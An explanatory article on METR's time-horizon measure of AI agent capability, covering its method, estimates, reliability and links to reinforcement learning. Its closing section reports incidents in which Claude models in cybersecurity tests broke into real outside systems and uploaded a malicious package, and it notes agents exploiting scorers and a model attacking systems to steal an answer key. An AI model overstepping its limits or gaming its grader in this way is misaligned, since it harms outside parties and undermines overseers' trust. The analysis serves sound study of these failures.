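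*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's earlier tasks had become too easy for the leading models. METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer, and the exponential growth continued. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task leading models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold in a year.

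The models did worse on work that called for judgement. In one task, they designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. In another, they graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Newsroom America also reports that METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. That rating is hard to reconcile with the finding that no design was useful, unless a design can meet METR's bar without being useful.

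Verifiable rewards may explain the gap between programming and judgement tasks. A test that runs in minutes can check the result of a week-long programming task, whereas it might take a year to learn whether a new research direction was worthwhile. But the two kinds of task also differ in subject and in how people grade them, so the gap alone is not enough to establish the cause.

Other evaluations of practical work found similar shortfalls. OpenAI reported in November that its models did worse on real tasks set by its employees than on METR's original, easier-to-check tasks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch AI's general index of capabilities, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

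### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR first finds out how long each task takes people. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. If two people succeed in one hour and four hours, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or times from its own checks of the tasks.

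A model then attempts each task several times in a harness that gives it tools, with limits on time and text. An automatic scorer marks each attempt as a pass or a failure. Because agents may exploit the scorer, METR uses language models, keyword searches and human readers to flag suspicious attempts, and several reviewers decide whether to change the score.

Finally, METR fits a curve to the results. Write t for the length of a task and σ for the S-shaped logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula. The predicted chance of success is

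P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t)).

The fit chooses h and β for each model. When t = h, the bracket is zero and the chance is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how quickly success declines on longer tasks. The length at which the model succeeds with probability p is

h(1/p − 1)^(1/β),

so the 80% time horizon is h(1/4)^(1/β). With h = 12 hours and β = 0.6, it is about 1.2 hours. METR gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks. It calculates confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling the families, the tasks and the attempts.

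The horizon measures how difficult the work is, not how long the agent runs. When agents complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people. The human times come from people new to the project, so a two-hour horizon means work that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knows the code might need much less time.

### Slips during a task and tasks beyond the model

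METR's curve declines much more slowly with task length than it would if every step carried the same risk of a fatal error. If human time stands in for the number of steps, constant risk would make success decay exponentially, and a model with a 12-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time at 3.9 hours and 25% of the time at 24 hours. With β = 0.6, METR's formula puts 80% success at 1.2 hours and gives 40% success at 24 hours.

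*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compares the two curves on mathematical programming problems. The curves rank the models almost identically and give horizons of the same order of magnitude. The paper treats the logistic curve as a convenient description of the data, not an explanation of how a model's reasoning breaks down.

Repeated attempts at the same task are more informative. If chance slips caused most failures, a model near its 50% horizon would solve most tasks on some attempts and fail them on others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across 26 models. If attempts were independent given task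 length, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts should have been all passes or all failures, but 83% were.

Many failures on long tasks therefore depend more on the particular task than on bad luck during the attempt. A longer task is more likely to require something the model consistently cannot do, or to lead it into a mistake it consistently fails to notice. Better recovery would help with the unnoticed mistakes, but pass rates do not show which of the two problems caused a failure.

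### Estimates from GPT-4o to late 2026

The table gives METR's estimates on the set of 228 tasks that it introduced in January 2026. The first five rows come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, and the last from Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, whose author works at METR:

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 minutes | 3 to 10 minutes |
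| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

In March 2026, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had made the curves too shallow, which raised the estimates for recent models. The correction lowered some of those estimates by up to 20%. The estimate for Opus 4.6 includes the correction, but the first five rows do not.

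The intervals widen towards the end because few tasks were long enough to challenge the newest models. Of the 228 tasks, 31 took eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with this set of tasks. The estimate of a working week reported in November relies on the newer, longer tasks.

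In January, Cotra forecast that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours, or about a working week. Opus 4.6 reached half the 24-hour central forecast within weeks.

The estimated growth rate of the horizon depends on the period and the tasks. METR's original data gave a doubling time of about seven months from 2019 to 2025. For models released since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days on the older tasks and 131 days on the January 2026 tasks. For models released since 2024, it was 109 days on the older tasks and 89 days on the new ones. The new tasks lowered the horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which increased the measured growth between them. The latest doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is within the range of these estimates.

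### How reliable the estimates are

A March 2026 analysis by METR tested how much the time-horizon estimate for Opus 4.6 depended on choices that seemed equally reasonable. Very easy tasks had a surprisingly large effect, because models occasionally fail them and the logistic curve can fit those failures only by becoming shallower. Counting every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success could only raise the model's success rate, yet it lowered the 50% horizon from 12 hours to nine. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

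A few tasks can change the estimated horizon just as much. About 15% of the tasks were public. Leaving them out lowered the horizon of Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model had scored high on a handful of public machine learning problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

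The human times are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The tasks that appear longest probably include some whose length was overestimated, which would make the best models' estimated horizons too long. One statistical correction suggests that leading models' horizons should be about 30% shorter, but any reduction from zero to 60% is plausible.

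Nguyen and Fithian questioned whether equal jumps in the time horizon mean equal progress. They reanalysed the results on the same 228 tasks with a method from educational testing, which estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. METR's formula assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes a person. Nguyen and Fithian allowed this relationship to curve, and found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take two minutes.

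Increasing a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The new curves also predicted success on unseen tasks better than the standard ones, and most of the improvement was for models with horizons between two and 15 minutes. The growth in horizon from GPT-4o to Claude 3.7 Sonnet crosses the flat stretch, so the minutes gained are a poor measure of how much those models improved.

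Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. Their direct estimates of model ability, once rescaled, almost coincide with METR's published points, so the plot may record rising ability well even where its labels in minutes and hours are inaccurate. They also warn that nothing guarantees a straight line for tasks longer than those in their data. The multi-day tasks that METR has since added could be unusually hard or easy for their length.

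*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong post from 29 November, examined the human times in more detail. METR treats the length of each task as exactly known, even when few people attempted it or nobody succeeded. Including that uncertainty widened the models' confidence intervals by 14%. A consistent error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, because successful times alone understate the difficulty of tasks that some people fail.

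The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of this analysis. An error that makes every task look twice as long doubles every horizon but doesn't change the growth rate. An error that grows with task length would change the rate, and ErnestScribbler could not rule one out. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, those tasks would look shorter than they should, and the true growth would be faster than the plot shows.

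### How much came from reinforcement learning

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a clear acceleration in several measures of ability that seems to coincide with the release of reasoning models in 2024, so the two may be linked. Those measures lean towards programming and mathematics, where verifiable rewards are easiest to use, and Epoch AI cautions that tasks with less certain answers may not have sped up as much.

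However, growth in reinforcement learning did not produce a sudden jump in time horizons. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) puts the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 before that. ryan_greenblatt had considered an eight-hour horizon possible by August 2025 if developers greatly scaled up reinforcement learning. They did, but progress was only moderately faster. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of training compute and could no longer expand so quickly. The November doubling time does not show a slowdown yet.

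Several other things improved during the same years, and each could help models complete longer tasks. Better pretraining gives reinforcement learning a stronger model to start from, while better harnesses and context compaction can raise an agent's score without changing its weights. More computation per attempt also lets a model think longer, check more of its work and try again.

METR has partly tested the effect of the harness. When it switched evaluation software, it ran the same models in both the old and new systems. On the larger set of tasks, o3's horizon was 116 minutes in one system and 119 in the other, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 56 and 57. The differences were larger on the older set, where Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 122 and 164 minutes. These effects are small compared with the growth from five minutes to 12 hours. But METR compared two general-purpose systems, and a harness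 that a developer builds around its own model may help more.

To isolate the effect of training, a study has to test the model before and after, keeping the starting weights, the harness and the limits on each attempt fixed. METR's plot compares finished products, which differ in all of these. DeepSWE-Preview comes close to the ideal, because Together AI trained it from an open model using only reinforcement learning. CodeMidas meets the same standard with a newer model and harder tasks. Both studies show that this training helps agents with long software tasks, but neither measured a METR time horizon, so they don't show how much of METR's trend it explains.

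### How CodeMidas changed the agent's behaviour

Ye and colleagues also examined what their model did differently after training, which bears on persistence more directly than its higher benchmark scores do. They compared attempts from early and late in training on three measures:

| Behaviour | Measure | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring the project | Distinct searches and file reads before the first edit | 27.2 | 40.1 |
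| Drafting code | Share of the written code that had already appeared in the reasoning | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| Checking the result | Distinct checks run after the last edit | 2.03 | 2.53 |

The first and third measures count repeated actions only once, so an agent cannot raise them by reopening the same lines of a file or rerunning the same test. The increases therefore mean that the agent looked at and checked a wider variety of things, and did not just run more commands.

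The same changes appeared to different degrees on benchmarks outside the training set, here comparing the first and last three tested versions of the model:

| Benchmark | Searches and reads before editing | Distinct checks after editing | Turns per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 23.1 → 35.5 | 0.80 → 0.96 | 37.3 → 50.1 |
| ProgramBench | 55.7 → 83.6 | 0.93 → 0.99 | 155.1 → 122.8 |
| Terminal-Bench v2.1 | 11.9 → 16.8 | 2.01 → 2.61 | 59.2 → 69.5 |

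During training, attempts became about a third longer on SWE-bench Pro, where the agent repairs existing software, and about a fifth shorter on ProgramBench, where it writes whole programs. The ProgramBench attempts became shorter even though the agent explored about 50% more before its first edit. Its results there also improved a great deal, so the agent did not simply learn to work longer. A plausible explanation is that reading more at the start reduced later rewriting, but the study does not test this.

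Ye and colleagues tested which habits went with success by comparing attempts by the same version of the model at the same task. Attempts in which the agent wrote and ran its own checks passed 4.2 percentage points more often, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.8 to 6.6. Exploration was the habit that grew most in absolute terms, but it had no clear link with success, at least among attempts at the same task. Attempts with more exploration passed only 0.7 points more often, with an interval from −1.9 to 3.7.

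Even the link with checking may not be causal. An agent that has nearly solved a task has something worth checking, while one that is lost may never get that far. The study also didn't count how often the agent found and repaired a mistake, which is the part of persistence that matters most on long tasks. More varied checks make errors easier to notice, but they don't ensure that the agent repairs them.

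Training also led the model to use more tokens per attempt on the held-back CodeMidas tasks, even though Ye and colleagues kept the limits the same before and after. Some of the gain attributed to training may therefore come from the agent learning to use more computation. A comparison at equal numbers of tokens would be needed to separate this effect from other improvements.

### Persistence in the wrong direction

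An agent that keeps pursuing its task can do harm when it has misunderstood its situation. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

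Anthropic attributed the incidents only partly to the configuration mistake. It also judged the models' behaviour misaligned, because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

The skills involved are the same ones that help an agent repair software. An agent recovers from a setback by trying another route and continuing, whether the obstacle is a missing package or someone else's login page. Time horizons and pass rates measure whether the agent reached the goal, so a run that got there by entering the wrong system would count as a success unless a reviewer caught it.

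Over many tasks, pass-or-fail rewards could teach a model to treat signs that something is wrong as distractions. An agent that stops because of such a sign gets zero, the same as one that fails, while an agent that carries on has some chance of getting 1. The training environment is also in fact a sandbox, so ignoring signs that it isn't has no bad consequences.

Anthropic's findings describe what the models did but do not establish that outcome rewards caused it, so this link is an inference. The models also had a simpler reason to continue, since according to their instructions nothing around them was real. Qi and colleagues provide the closest experimental evidence. Their model began attacking outside systems for an answer key only after training on environments with known loopholes. They deliberately used unusually faulty environments, so the experiment shows that reinforcement learning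 can produce such behaviour, but not that it did so in these four cases.

If the inference is right, environments should include tasks in which stopping is correct and earns the reward. A cybersecurity exercise could contain clear signs that a reachable machine belongs to an outsider, and its checker could give zero reward to any attempt that touches it. On ImpossibleBench, the option to stop and ask for a human worked much better for GPT-5 than for Claude Opus 4.1, so offering the option may not be enough unless training also rewards using it.
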